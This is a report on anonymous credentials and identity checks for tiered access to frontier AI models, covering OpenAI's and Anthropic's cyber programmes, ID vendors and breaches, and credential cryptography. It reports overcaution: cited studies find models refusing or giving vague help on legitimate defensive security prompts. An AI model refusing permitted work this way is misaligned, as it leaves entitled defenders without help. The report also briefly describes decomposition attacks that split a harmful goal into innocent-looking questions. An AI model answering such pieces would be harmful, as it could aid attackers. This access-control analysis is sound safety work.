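# Anonymous Credentials for Tiered Access to Frontier AI Models

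## What would it mean to pass an identity check without being identified?

An anonymous credential is a signed digital certificate that lets a person prove a fact about themselves, such as being over 18 or working for a hospital, without revealing who they are. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed the idea in the 1980s, and a few web services now use simple forms of it. It could also help control access to frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. The developers who run these models now check users' identities before unlocking the riskiest capabilities, chiefly in cybersecurity and biology. This is a form of tiered access, in which users get different capabilities, or weaker refusals, depending on how thoroughly the developer has vetted them. The check borrows from KYC (know your customer) in banking, where a bank establishes a customer's real identity and risk before providing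 service. With an anonymous credential, the user would still have to pass a check, but the developer would learn only that the user had passed.

### Why developers vet users as well as requests

Much of what helps a defender also helps an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". An owner who wants to patch the code might type this, and so might a thief who has copied the code and wants to break into the systems that run it.

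Biology has the same problem. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher may need to know that, and so may someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. A careful attacker would split the project into ordinary-looking questions like this one and combine the answers, rather than ask for the altered virus outright. This is called a decomposition attack.

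A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and can run classifiers (programs that sort text into safe and unsafe) on its inputs and outputs. Both methods rely almost entirely on the text. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on defenders in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They used 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote while defending live systems against professional attackers in a US collegiate competition. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, but the three models in the study, all from 2024, refused or gave only vague help on 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off ways into a machine, and zero for reading logs.

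Telling the model about one's authority did not help. When a prompt contained a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), the models refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% without one. That comparison proves little by itself, because students may have mentioned their authority mostly when the task was already sensitive. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused prompts without the claim, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, because a model that refuses once will sometimes answer on a second try. But an attacker can type such claims too, which is a good reason to give them no credit. The complaint has persisted with newer models. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models in August 2026.

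Wybitul proposes getting the context from outside the conversation, through ID checks, institutional affiliations or official certificates, which are harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt. The system would refuse grey-zone requests by default and unlock each category of knowledge for users with the matching verification. OpenAI already runs a programme of roughly this kind for cybersecurity. Wybitul concedes that tying real identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and privacy-preserving logs. Those remedies depend on the developer's good conduct. A credential could go further if it prevented the developer from ever linking names to requests.

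### A penetration tester wants a cyber model

Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems so that they can fix the holes before a criminal finds them. A tester might want a cyber model, which has extra training in security work and refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* lists penetration testing among the kinds of authorised work that still run into refusals and may need the specialised model.

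The difference between an ordinary model and a specialised one can be very large. OpenAI tested both kinds on an internal set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Removing the external filters around the ordinary model raised its completion rate only to 2.0%, because the model itself still refused.

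The tester's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request to the developer's servers includes a prompt and a secret key. The developer uses the key to identify which account to charge, so it can ordinarily link every request to an account holder's name.

Suppose the developer will unlock the cyber model under the following access policy, invented for illustration:

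> role = security tester AND employer on the approved list AND country not excluded AND credential unexpired

All four conditions have to hold, but none of them includes the tester's name. A developer that does its own vetting still needs the name to call the employer or match a passport to a face. If someone else has done the vetting and will vouch for the result, the developer can in principle do without the name.

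### Issuer, holder and verifier

Many everyday documents rely on this sort of vouching. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a university (the issuer) that certifies a degree, a graduate (the holder) who keeps the certificate and an employer (the verifier) who checks it before hiring. In the penetration tester's case, the issuer might be the tester's firm, a professional body or a government office. The tester is the holder, and the AI developer is the verifier. The credential contains attributes (name, employer, role, country, expiry date), which the issuer signs digitally so that a verifier can detect any later change.

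A holder can present a credential without the issuer knowing, whereas with the "sign in with" buttons on many websites, the company that vouches for the user takes part in every login. Credentials can lose this advantage if the verifier has to ask the issuer each time whether the credential is still valid, a problem the web standards body W3C (2026) raises in its threat model for digital credentials.

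Someone who presents a paper document usually shows everything on it. If a cryptocurrency exchange accepts only people over 25 who live outside New York, a customer who proves this with a driving licence also reveals a home address, an exact date of birth, a height and an eye colour. With a suitable digital licence, the same person could prove only "over 25 and not resident in New York", and the exchange would learn nothing else on the card. W3C describes a range of options, in which a person can show a whole passport, show only the date of birth, prove only an age, or prove only that they are an adult. Showing some attributes while hiding the rest is called selective disclosure. Proving a condition without showing the attribute behind it usually requires a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

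The choice between these matters to the tester because selective disclosure could hide the name and still reveal employer, role and country, and a small firm may have only one security tester in a given country. Kagi, a paid search engine whose subscribers can search anonymously, met the same problem when it considered letting anonymous users send a preferred language with each search. It estimated from its own traffic that, among 1,000 such users, about one would have the tenth most common setting. Kagi could then have linked all of that person's searches to each other, so it left the feature out.

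A request's anonymity set is the group of people who could have made it, and each attribute the holder reveals can shrink that group. A proof that reveals only that the holder satisfies the access policy hides them among everyone else who does. If the developer admits forty people to its most dangerous tier, no cryptography can make the anonymity set for a request at that tier larger than forty.

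*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the W3C standard for such credentials, warns that verifying a credential does not show its claims to be true. A careless employer can sign a statement that a salesman is a security tester. OpenAI allows its cyber tiers only for work on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test, and even a true statement of the tester's role, employer and country does not show whether a client gave permission to test a particular server. Wybitul's dilemma was about who is asking and why, and the credential in the example addresses who is asking but gives only limited evidence of why.

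### Identity, linkage and content

A developer can know three things about a user: who the user is (identity), which requests come from the same user (linkage), and what the requests contain (content). W3C similarly distinguishes between identifying people, linking their actions and disclosing their data, and adds that linking can harm someone's privacy even when it doesn't reveal their identity. Its model stops at the presentation of the credential, so the data it covers are mostly facts in the credential. With an AI service, the prompts are likely to be more sensitive than those facts.

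A developer can link a person's requests without knowing who that person is. Many businesses build products on OpenAI's API, and OpenAI encourages them to attach a "safety identifier" to each request so that it can trace abuse to one end user without disrupting the business's other customers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making this identifier by hashing the user's name or email address, which means running it through a function that always turns the same input into the same scrambled string. OpenAI then receives no name but can link everything that one person has asked. This protection is fairly weak, because if the business uses a plain hash, anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for a match.

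Even without an identifier, the content of requests can link them to the same person. Kagi's anonymous subscribers authenticate with single-use tokens, which Kagi cannot connect to one another or to an account. But Kagi notes that if someone searches for lunch places near the same street address at 11:58 every day, a server that records searches could guess that they come from one person. The server can also see the IP address, the network address a request comes from, unless the user hides it by other means.

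The content of a conversation can sometimes link it to a known account. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, compared anonymised conversations with older ones whose authors the simulated developer already knew. They correctly matched at least one conversation for about 50–75% of the known users of coding agents, a group of only about 30 people, and for up to about 10% of the known users of a general chatbot. At these match rates, they also falsely matched one in ten of the users who were not in the developer's records.

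The opposite arrangement also exists. A developer can know who a customer is and agree by contract not to store prompts and responses after processing them, a term known as zero data retention. OpenAI handles this separately from approval for its cyber programme, so a security firm can complete the vetting, with its name on file, and also arrange for OpenAI not to retain its prompts.

### A weak and a strong reading

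In the weak reading of the question, the developer may know who is approved but not which requests they make. The tester would send the developer proof of identity and employment, much as now, and receive a credential. The developer could not trace later use of the credential back to that application.

Kagi works this way. A subscriber logs in to an ordinary account, generates up to 2,000 tokens a month, and spends one with each search. Kagi can see that a token is valid but not which subscriber generated it. Kagi both issues and verifies the tokens, but they stay unlinkable even if it runs dishonest software on its servers, provided that the subscriber's software is correct. In 2023, the browser company Brave applied the same idea to its AI assistant, Leo, giving paying users "unlinkable tokens" that validated a subscription without connecting the purchase to its use. These cases show that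 the weak reading is technically workable. They are less informative about whether a developer would accept it for a cyber model, because Kagi and Brave needed to know only that someone had paid, and a mistake cost them the price of a subscription.

In the strong reading, the developer never learns the testers' names. Another body checks each tester's passport and employment and issues the credential, and the developer sees only proof that the tester meets the access policy. The developer therefore has no list of approved testers that could be stolen, but the issuer does. W3C lists collusion between an issuer and a verifier, here the developer, as a threat to credential holders, so a strong design has to keep a tester's requests untraceable even if the two pool their records. The drawback for the developer is that it has no identity records of its own to consult if the issuer's checks turn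 out to have been careless.

Neither reading settles whether the developer can link a user's requests to each other. W3C uses a scale that runs from a legal name through a persistent pseudonym and linkable anonymity to unlinkable anonymity. A tester whose name the developer doesn't know could still use the same pseudonym for every request, which would let the developer notice a suspicious series and cut it off. Or the developer could have no way to link one request to another. W3C suggests moving towards unlinkable anonymity where the use case allows it. That is easier to accept for a search engine than for a cyber or biology model, because a developer that fears decomposition attacks needs to see which ordinary-looking questions came from the same person.

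## How do developers check users today, and what do they learn?

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) both check identities before they relax their models' refusals for security work. They attach the approval to an account or organisation they can identify. The penetration tester in the example could get some extra help from either company by applying alone and showing an ID, but the tester's firm would have to apply for the most permissive access.

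### How OpenAI's checks grew

OpenAI introduced a check called Verified Organization in April 2025. Someone at the customer's organisation had to show a government ID to unlock OpenAI's most advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Each ID could verify only one organisation in 90 days. The check linked each account to a real person and made it harder to open many new accounts, but an ID doesn't show whether its owner works in security.

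With Trusted Access for Cyber, launched as a pilot in February 2026, OpenAI also began asking what the access was for. OpenAI described it as an "identity and trust-based framework" and ran an invitation-only programme alongside it for teams that needed even more permissive models. In April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. In August OpenAI divided approved users into two tiers, Blue and Red, under the name of its cybersecurity product suite, Daybreak.

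By late November, approved users got fewer refusals only if they or their administrator had switched Daybreak on.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Code review, threat modelling and patching, with ordinary refusals |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier general models, for work such as malware analysis and incident response |
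| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on newer general models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Red organisations only | GPT-6 Cyber |

In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says a few may have Red as an exception. OpenAI doesn't explain the restriction, but one likely reason is that an organisation can supply controls that a person working alone cannot. Its administrator has to submit the application and then decides which employees or projects get access, so OpenAI has someone to hold responsible if an employee misuses the model.

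### What applicants hand over

An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan and a hardware security key before starting the identity check. The check includes a government ID and KYC checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The ID must be a physical document with a full name, date of birth and photograph, and OpenAI may also request a selfie. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* allows each person to verify only one account or organisation, and rules out mobile driving licences and digital ID cards. OpenAI would therefore not accept a digital licence that could prove "over 18" and nothing else.

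Organisations give OpenAI their legal name and address, and a tax or registration number if asked. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and run compliance or risk screening. Applicants to Daybreak may also have to describe their security capabilities, the defensive work they want help with, and the OpenAI account they expect to use.

OpenAI says it may vet a large customer as an organisation instead of checking individuals, so the customer's employees may not have to show OpenAI an ID. The customer's administrator then enables access for particular employees or for an API project. A project's API key identifies the project, so OpenAI may not know which employee sent a request unless the customer adds that information. This partly resembles the arrangement in which an employer vouches for a tester, though OpenAI still knows who the employer is.

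OpenAI also makes judgements that are hard to write as an access policy. It considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The four conditions in the invented example policy were each either true or false, but whether an applicant is likely to strengthen the ecosystem is a matter of judgement. A credential could record the outcome, for instance as an attribute meaning "approved for Red", but whoever made the judgement would probably need to know the applicant's name and look at their work.

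OpenAI states in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these checks will not prevent all potential misuse and that they work alongside its other safeguards. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue users and told them to apply again. It could identify them because it knew which accounts had gone through the faulty process. If it had issued unlinkable credentials that could not be revoked individually, it might have had to cancel a whole batch, including those issued correctly.

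### GPT-6 Cyber and the allowlist

OpenAI's 5 November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. An organisation with Red still needs separate approval to use the model, and OpenAI must verify its security setup. For API requests, the customer's outgoing IP address must also be on an allowlist of addresses from which the service accepts requests.

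An allowlist is a sensible precaution because it limits where a thief could use a copied key, but it would largely defeat an anonymous credential. Suppose the tester's firm proved only that it was approved for GPT-6 Cyber. If the request came from an address that OpenAI had registered to that firm, OpenAI would still know who sent it. To hide the firm's identity, OpenAI would have to drop the allowlist or let an intermediary check the address and forward the request from its own address.

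### Anthropic wants evidence of the work

Anthropic's checks for security professionals go into more detail about the applicant's profession. Since October 2026 its scheme has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

- Defense Access, for work such as malware analysis and incident response, is open to individuals and organisations.
- Red Team Access, for authorised penetration testing and exploit development, is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each.
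- Specialized Access, for testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, is also limited to organisations, with up to 25 users each. Anthropic reviews every application in collaboration with the US government.

For Red Team Access, organisations must attest that they run background checks and use company-domain accounts and devices they control. A freelance tester would struggle to meet some of these conditions, and running a background check on themselves would provide little assurance.

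A penetration testing firm can support its application to Anthropic with an accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public register. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

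Much of this evidence is already a kind of credential, with the accreditation body as issuer and Anthropic as verifier. For now, the evidence must carry the applicant's name, because Anthropic has to match that name to the organisation it is verifying. A signed credential could let a firm prove that it is accredited without revealing which firm it is.

Other parts of the review would be harder to convert. Under an October version of Anthropic's rules for the programme, an organisation might not qualify if, among other reasons, its legal environment allowed someone to compel it to hand over access, or its customers were mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. An accreditation body that tests technical skill has no particular reason to record either of these facts.

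Approval applies to only one of a firm's accounts. Its Claude account and its account for Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for API customers, count as separate organisations. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the company issues a grant to the organisation, which then assigns it to particular workspaces. In the upper two tiers, the organisation can add only people on the team named in its application. A firm that wants cyber models from both OpenAI and Anthropic has to apply to each. Anthropic says its Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. A credential that several developers accepted could spare firms and reviewers some of this repetition, whether or not it was anonymous.

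### Biology access is narrower

Users approved for Anthropic's cyber programme remain subject to its biology safeguards at every tier. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries, and that researchers in those fields would have to use its Opus models. It was setting up an access programme with the US government to let life scientists use the more capable Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants.

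OpenAI requires applicants to its own biology programme to have a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation and the authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research purpose must also fit the institution's mission. A university could easily confirm the affiliation, but a credential issued to a member of staff once a year would not show whether a particular project fits the institution's mission.

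### Anthropic's passport check and its age check

Anthropic has two ways of learning something about a user through an outside company, and they give it very different amounts of information.

The first check establishes identity. Anthropic uses the company Persona to verify identity, and may require this when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, including those in the cyber programme. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Like OpenAI, Anthropic refuses mobile driving licences and other digital IDs. Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems, but it can open the records through Persona's platform when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

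Anthropic says it is also the "data controller", meaning it sets the rules for how the data are used and how long they are kept. An earlier version of the same page added that Persona processes the data under Anthropic's instructions and deletes them within limits set by Anthropic and the law. Because Persona keeps the images, a thief who broke into Anthropic's own storage would not find them, but Anthropic can still look up a user's identity.

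The second check establishes only age. When Anthropic detects signs that a user may be under 18, it disables the account and emails the user a link to Yoti, an age-verification company. The user can upload an ID, take a selfie so that Yoti's software can estimate their age, or share a verified "over 18" attribute from Yoti's digital ID app. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that Yoti deletes the images and personal data after the check, and that Anthropic receives only a pass or fail result.

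The Yoti app option is a small working example of selective disclosure, but Anthropic refuses digital IDs for its other check, which uses Persona. This is probably because the checks have different purposes. Anthropic only needs to know from Yoti that someone is an adult, while it uses Persona to find out who the person is, partly so that it can enforce its rules against them later.

### Why a yes or no isn't an anonymous credential

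Yoti hides the evidence of the user's age from Anthropic and reveals very little in its result, but the user is not anonymous because the result is tied to a particular account. Anthropic sends the link to the account's email address and reinstates the account if the user passes. It then receives every prompt under that account, which is also linked to payment details if the user pays for a subscription.

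Something has to link Yoti's answer to the right account, such as a reference number in the URL. If both companies kept their records, they could presumably work together to match a face or a passport to an account and its prompts. Yoti prevents this by deleting the data, but the user has to trust Yoti to do it. An anonymous credential built to withstand such collusion would not depend on that trust.

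A developer could still use the Yoti arrangement for cyber access. An outside body would check the tester's passport and job, and tell the developer only that a certain account met the policy. The developer would receive less identity information but could still link the account's requests and suspend it for misuse. This needs no new cryptography, but the account itself may identify the user through a work email address or a bank card.

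### Objections and breaches

Some developers objected when OpenAI introduced its organisation check. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one complained about handing over biometric data that a bankrupt partner might auction or a hacker might steal. Another post, *We need to talk about org verification*, quotes Persona's terms, which allow it to keep face-scan data for up to three years after a user's last interaction with it. The developer who wrote that post also found a function in Persona's documentation that lets a customer such as OpenAI retrieve a user's government ID check. OpenAI could therefore obtain the data, but the documentation doesn't show whether it did.

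In February 2026 researchers found nearly 2,500 files of Persona's front-end code open to anyone on the internet. Gioino (2026) reported that the files showed Persona compared faces with watchlists and screened for politically exposed persons, people whose public positions make them a higher corruption risk. Persona replied that the files came from an isolated test environment and that no personal data had leaked, according to Malwarebytes' *[updated] Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). The company added that none of its customers used all 269 possible checks. The incident shows how much an "identity check" can include, and a user who submits a passport has no obvious way to tell which checks the developer has chosen.

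Breaches involving other companies have exposed the identity documents themselves. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach at an outside customer service provider. Techdirt's *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* (2025) reported that the exposed data included photos of government IDs from users who had appealed decisions about their age. Appeals are a weak point because someone usually has to look at the document again. Anthropic also gives appeals as an example of when it might access Persona's records.

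A far larger breach followed at IDScan.net, which authenticates IDs for businesses such as banks, gun stores and cannabis retailers. The company's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to part of its cloud systems from 4 April to 2 September 2026. The data may have included names, dates of birth, and licence and passport numbers. The Record's *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* reports that the journalist Brian Krebs found the scans on a criminal marketplace and confirmed samples by searching for his own records and those of others. Gonzales's *IDScan Breach Filing* (2026) reports that a later filing listed 13 million people affected. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the marketplace's 153 million counts licence scans and the filing's 13 million counts people.

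These breaches are a good reason to keep fewer copies of people's documents, but a weaker reason to adopt anonymous credentials, because a vendor that deletes each image after checking it, as Yoti says it does, would also have much less data to leak. A credential could let people show their documents less often, but its issuer would still need protection from breaches.

### Who holds what

The table below compares the existing checks with the weak and strong readings of an anonymous credential. It lists what each party can obtain, which may be more than that party normally looks at. The linking column covers only links made through the account or credential, though the prompts may also identify the user. In every row the developer still receives the prompts, so changing the identity check alone would not keep them private.

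| Scheme | Name | ID image | Who can link prompts to the checked user | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue for an individual | OpenAI | OpenAI or its identity vendor | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | OpenAI knows the organisation; the employer knows which staff have access | Possibly none for ordinary staff | OpenAI, at least to the organisation | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Persona check | Persona and Anthropic | Persona, with access for Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
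| Anthropic, Yoti age check | Yoti briefly, if the user shows an ID; Anthropic only if the account reveals it | Yoti, until it has checked the age | Anthropic, to the account that passed | Anthropic |
| Anonymous credential, weak reading | Developer | Developer or its vendor | Nobody | Developer |
| Anonymous credential, strong reading | Issuer | Issuer, if it keeps a copy | Nobody | Developer |

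## How can a user prove that an access policy is met and nothing more?

OpenAI and Anthropic collect facts about an applicant, assess them and record the result on the applicant's account. Cryptographers have developed methods that let the user keep those facts and send the developer only a proof that the facts satisfy its policy. The mathematics works, though some versions are slow, and even a one-word answer can reveal a lot about a person.

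### Attribute-based access control

The penetration tester's example policy set conditions on role, employer, country and expiry date. Computer scientists call this kind of rule attribute-based access control (ABAC). Older systems list the people who may use each resource, or give each person a role such as "administrator" and attach permissions to it. An ABAC system decides based on facts about the user and the circumstances of the request, so it can admit someone who isn't on any list.

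XACML, a standard language for writing such policies, divides the work among several components. An enforcement point intercepts the request, an information point supplies the user's attributes, and a decision point compares them with the policy and returns "allow" or "deny". If an AI developer built this in the ordinary way, its information point would be a database of testers' names, employers and countries. Whoever runs the database would have all of these facts, even though only some are needed to check the policy.

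### SSIBAC leaves the attributes with the user

Self-sovereign identity is an approach in which people keep their own signed credentials in a digital wallet and choose what to show. It gives them a way to prove facts, but it doesn't specify how a service should turn those facts into an access decision. Belchior, Putz and colleagues, in *SSIBAC* (2020), combined it with ABAC by moving the sensitive attributes out of the service's database and into the wallet. Applied to the tester, their procedure would run as follows:

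1. An issuer, such as a professional body, checks the tester and signs a credential. A public registry (a blockchain in the prototype) holds what others need to check it, such as the issuer's public key.
2. The tester asks for the cyber model.
3. The developer's software looks up the policy for that model and turns it into a presentation request, a machine-readable statement of what the tester must prove.
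4. The tester's wallet replies with a presentation, which can reveal some attributes and prove conditions about others in zero knowledge.
5. The developer's software checks that the presentation is valid and comes from an issuer it trusts.
6. A decision engine takes the result, adds any other considerations, such as the day of the week, and allows or denies access.

Belchior and colleagues illustrated this with a graduate called Alice and a jobs website. Alice's diploma credential contained her name, age, course and grade. The site's research vacancies were open only to people with a qualification above level 6 on the European scale, meaning a master's degree or a doctorate. The site required proof of only that condition. Alice had a bachelor's degree, which is level 6, so the engine rejected her without receiving her age or grade.

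The paper reports that the prototype processed 55,000 access requests per second with a latency of 3 seconds. The first figure is only the rate at which the engine could evaluate a policy once it had the result of a proof. A complete request, in which the wallet built a proof and the site checked it, took about 0.9 seconds. The reported latency (more exactly, 3.39 seconds) also includes 2.23 seconds spent issuing ten credentials. A tester would collect a credential once and use it many times, so 0.9 seconds is the most relevant figure.

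The decision engine still receives quite a lot of information. It has access to the result of the proof, any attribute that the wallet had to reveal and anything the service stores itself, such as a user ID. It may also receive a decentralised identifier, which is a label with a key pair that the user controls. If Alice uses the same identifier on every visit, the site can link her visits. Belchior and colleagues claim unlinkability only for people who use a separate identifier for each purpose, and even then a developer could link all the requests made for one purpose. They also suggest that the engine might check whether Alice has already accepted another job, which would require some record of her even if her wallet reveals very little.

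Belchior and colleagues assume that the service is "honest-but-curious", meaning it applies the policy correctly but may try to learn more than it should. Users cannot confirm that the policy is applied correctly, because the service runs the engine. Belchior and colleagues list this dependence on a single engine as a limitation of the design.

### Putting the whole policy inside the proof

SSIBAC let users prove a single comparison, such as "above level 6", without revealing their actual level. Later designs extended this to more of the policy. *Self sovereign and blockchain based access control* (Lisi and Mori, 2023) extended XACML with "private attributes", whose values count towards the decision without being disclosed. REGKYC (Xiong, Huth and Knottenbelt, 2025) applied ABAC to KYC attributes on blockchains, and also lets authorised parties uncover the identity of malicious users.

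*Privacy-Preserving On-chain Permissioning for KYC-Compliant Decentralized Applications* (Piper, Wolf and Heiss, 2025) explains in detail how to make the policy test part of the proof. Its example is a cryptocurrency trading pool whose traders must live in a particular country, be at least 18 and not appear on a sanctions list. In existing pools of this kind, a KYC company looks at all of a trader's documents and adds the trader to a whitelist. In the new design, the trader's own computer runs a small fixed program, called a circuit, on the credential and produces a proof that the program ran correctly and that every test passed.

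The design involves three checks. The first is that the person presenting the credential holds the secret key that belongs to it, which they show by signing a nonce, a random number used only once. The second is that a trusted issuer signed the credential, and the third is that the attributes satisfy the policy. The program can test several kinds of condition, and they happen to fit the tester's policy well:

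| Condition in the tester's policy | Kind of test |
|---|---|
| Role = security tester | Equality |
| Employer on the approved list | Membership of a set |
| Country not excluded | Non-membership of a set |
| Credential unexpired | Comparison with today's date |

For the two list conditions, the developer can compress each list into one short value with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. The tester can then prove that an employer is on the list without revealing which entry it is.

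The prototype was slow. A proof with 16 equality conditions took 26 seconds on a laptop processor, and one with 16 membership conditions took 75. Piper and colleagues cut these times to 11 and 52 seconds by checking the issuer's signatures outside the proof. But the verifier then sees the signatures and the hashes they cover, and can recognise them next time. They acknowledge that observers could use this to link transactions. This would not be worthwhile for the tester, who would lose unlinkability to save 15 to 23 seconds per proof.

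Piper and colleagues do not trust the pool's owner to apply the policy fairly, so a smart contract, a program that runs publicly on a blockchain, applies it instead. A smart contract would help less with an AI model, because the developer runs the model on its own servers and could refuse a request that the contract had approved. Publishing the policy would still let users check that the developer applies the same rule to everyone.

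### Salted hashes hide attributes but leave a fingerprint

Most digital IDs now in use hide attributes with a simpler method, salted hashes. The issuer adds a different random string, called a salt, to each attribute and hashes the result. It signs the list of hashes and gives the signed list to the holder, along with the attributes and salts. To reveal a country, the holder sends the country and its salt, and the verifier recomputes the hash and checks that it is in the signed list. The salt prevents the guessing attack that works against a plain hash of an email address.

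Mobile driving licences and SD-JWT, a format for web credentials, use this method. The method can reveal or hide an attribute but cannot prove a condition about it. The tester would have to reveal their country to prove "country not excluded", unless the issuer had included a ready-made attribute such as "eligible for the cyber model: yes".

Every presentation also contains the same signature from the issuer and the same public key from the holder's device. Two verifiers can compare these values and recognise the person, even if the person reveals only that they are over 18. Frigo and shelat (2024) point out in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* that an expiry time can have the same effect.

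The usual remedy is for the issuer to supply a batch of credentials, each with its own signature and key, and for the wallet to use each one once. Verifiers then can't link uses by themselves, but they can with the issuer's help, because the issuer has seen every signature in the batch and knows who received it. Such linking would violate the strong reading of anonymous access.

### BBS signatures change their appearance

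BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, let the holder disguise the issuer's signature differently each time it is used. They rely on points on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily add these points together or multiply one by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover that number from the result with an ordinary computer.

The scheme has fixed public points G, H₁, …, Hₙ, with one H for each attribute. The issuer keeps a secret number x and publishes a matching public key. To sign, it writes the attributes as numbers m₁, …, mₙ, picks a random number e and computes:

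> B = G + m₁H₁ + m₂H₂ + … + mₙHₙ
>
> A = B / (x + e)

Dividing by x + e means multiplying by its inverse in the curve's modular arithmetic. The signature is the pair (A, e). Changing any attribute changes B, and only someone who knows x can compute a matching A.

When the tester wants access, the wallet picks a new random number r and computes:

> A′ = rA
>
> B′ = rB − eA′

If the signature is genuine, B′ equals xA′. The developer can test this without knowing x, using the issuer's public key and an operation called a pairing. Because r is new each time, A′ looks like a random point, and the developer cannot match it to A or to an earlier A′.

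This test alone would not be enough. Someone who had seen one valid pair of points could multiply both by the same number and obtain another valid pair. The wallet therefore also proves that it knows r, e and a set of attributes that produce B′ from the public points. It does this with a Schnorr proof, a standard method of showing that one knows a secret number. In the simplest case, the prover knows a number z that turns a public point K into another public point Z = zK. The exchange has three steps:

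1. The prover picks a random number t and sends R = tK.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c.
3. The prover sends s = t + cz, and the verifier checks that sK = R + cZ.

The random t masks z in the final answer, and a prover who did not know z would almost certainly fail an unpredictable challenge. In the BBS proof, the wallet proves in this way that it knows all the hidden numbers together. If the tester chooses to reveal an attribute, the developer puts its value directly into the equation.

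Lehmann (2026), in *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials*, puts a BBS proof at roughly 10 milliseconds and 1 kilobyte. BBS supports selective disclosure directly, and cryptographers can add proofs of conditions such as "expiry date later than today".

The main obstacle is the phone's secure chip. Issuers often want to tie a credential to a secret key in that chip so that the holder cannot simply copy the credential to someone else. These chips can produce ECDSA signatures, an older kind, on a curve that does not support the pairings BBS needs. In *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones*, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026) therefore let the issuer sign with BBS and the phone with ECDSA, and connected the two with proofs that do not reveal the phone's key. Their smallest proof was about 1.5 kilobytes and took 344 milliseconds to produce. A more conservative version avoided circuits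 and took about as long, but its proof was 172 kilobytes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs over ordinary IDs

A third approach leaves the issuer's signature as it is and hides it inside a general zero-knowledge proof. Longfellow, which Frigo and shelat built at Google, does this for mobile driving licences. The holder's phone proves that it has a licence with a valid ECDSA signature, that today's date falls within the licence's validity period, and that the phone's secure chip has signed a message for this session. The verifier sees the issuer's public key, the name and value of the attribute revealed (such as "over 18: yes"), the current time and the details of the session. The rest of the licence stays hidden, including its signature, exact dates and device key.

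Earlier systems that worked with ordinary signatures took 54 to 160 seconds to produce a proof. In 2024, Frigo and shelat reported 1.17 seconds on a Pixel 6 Pro phone, plus 0.68 seconds to check the proof. By 2026, Lehmann and Zacharakis put the proving time at about 500 milliseconds and the proof size at 300 kilobytes.

Longfellow also needs no trusted setup. Some other systems begin with a ceremony that generates shared parameters, and anyone who kept the secrets from that ceremony could forge proofs. Frigo and shelat thought such a ceremony would be impractical because every US state and many other bodies issue IDs.

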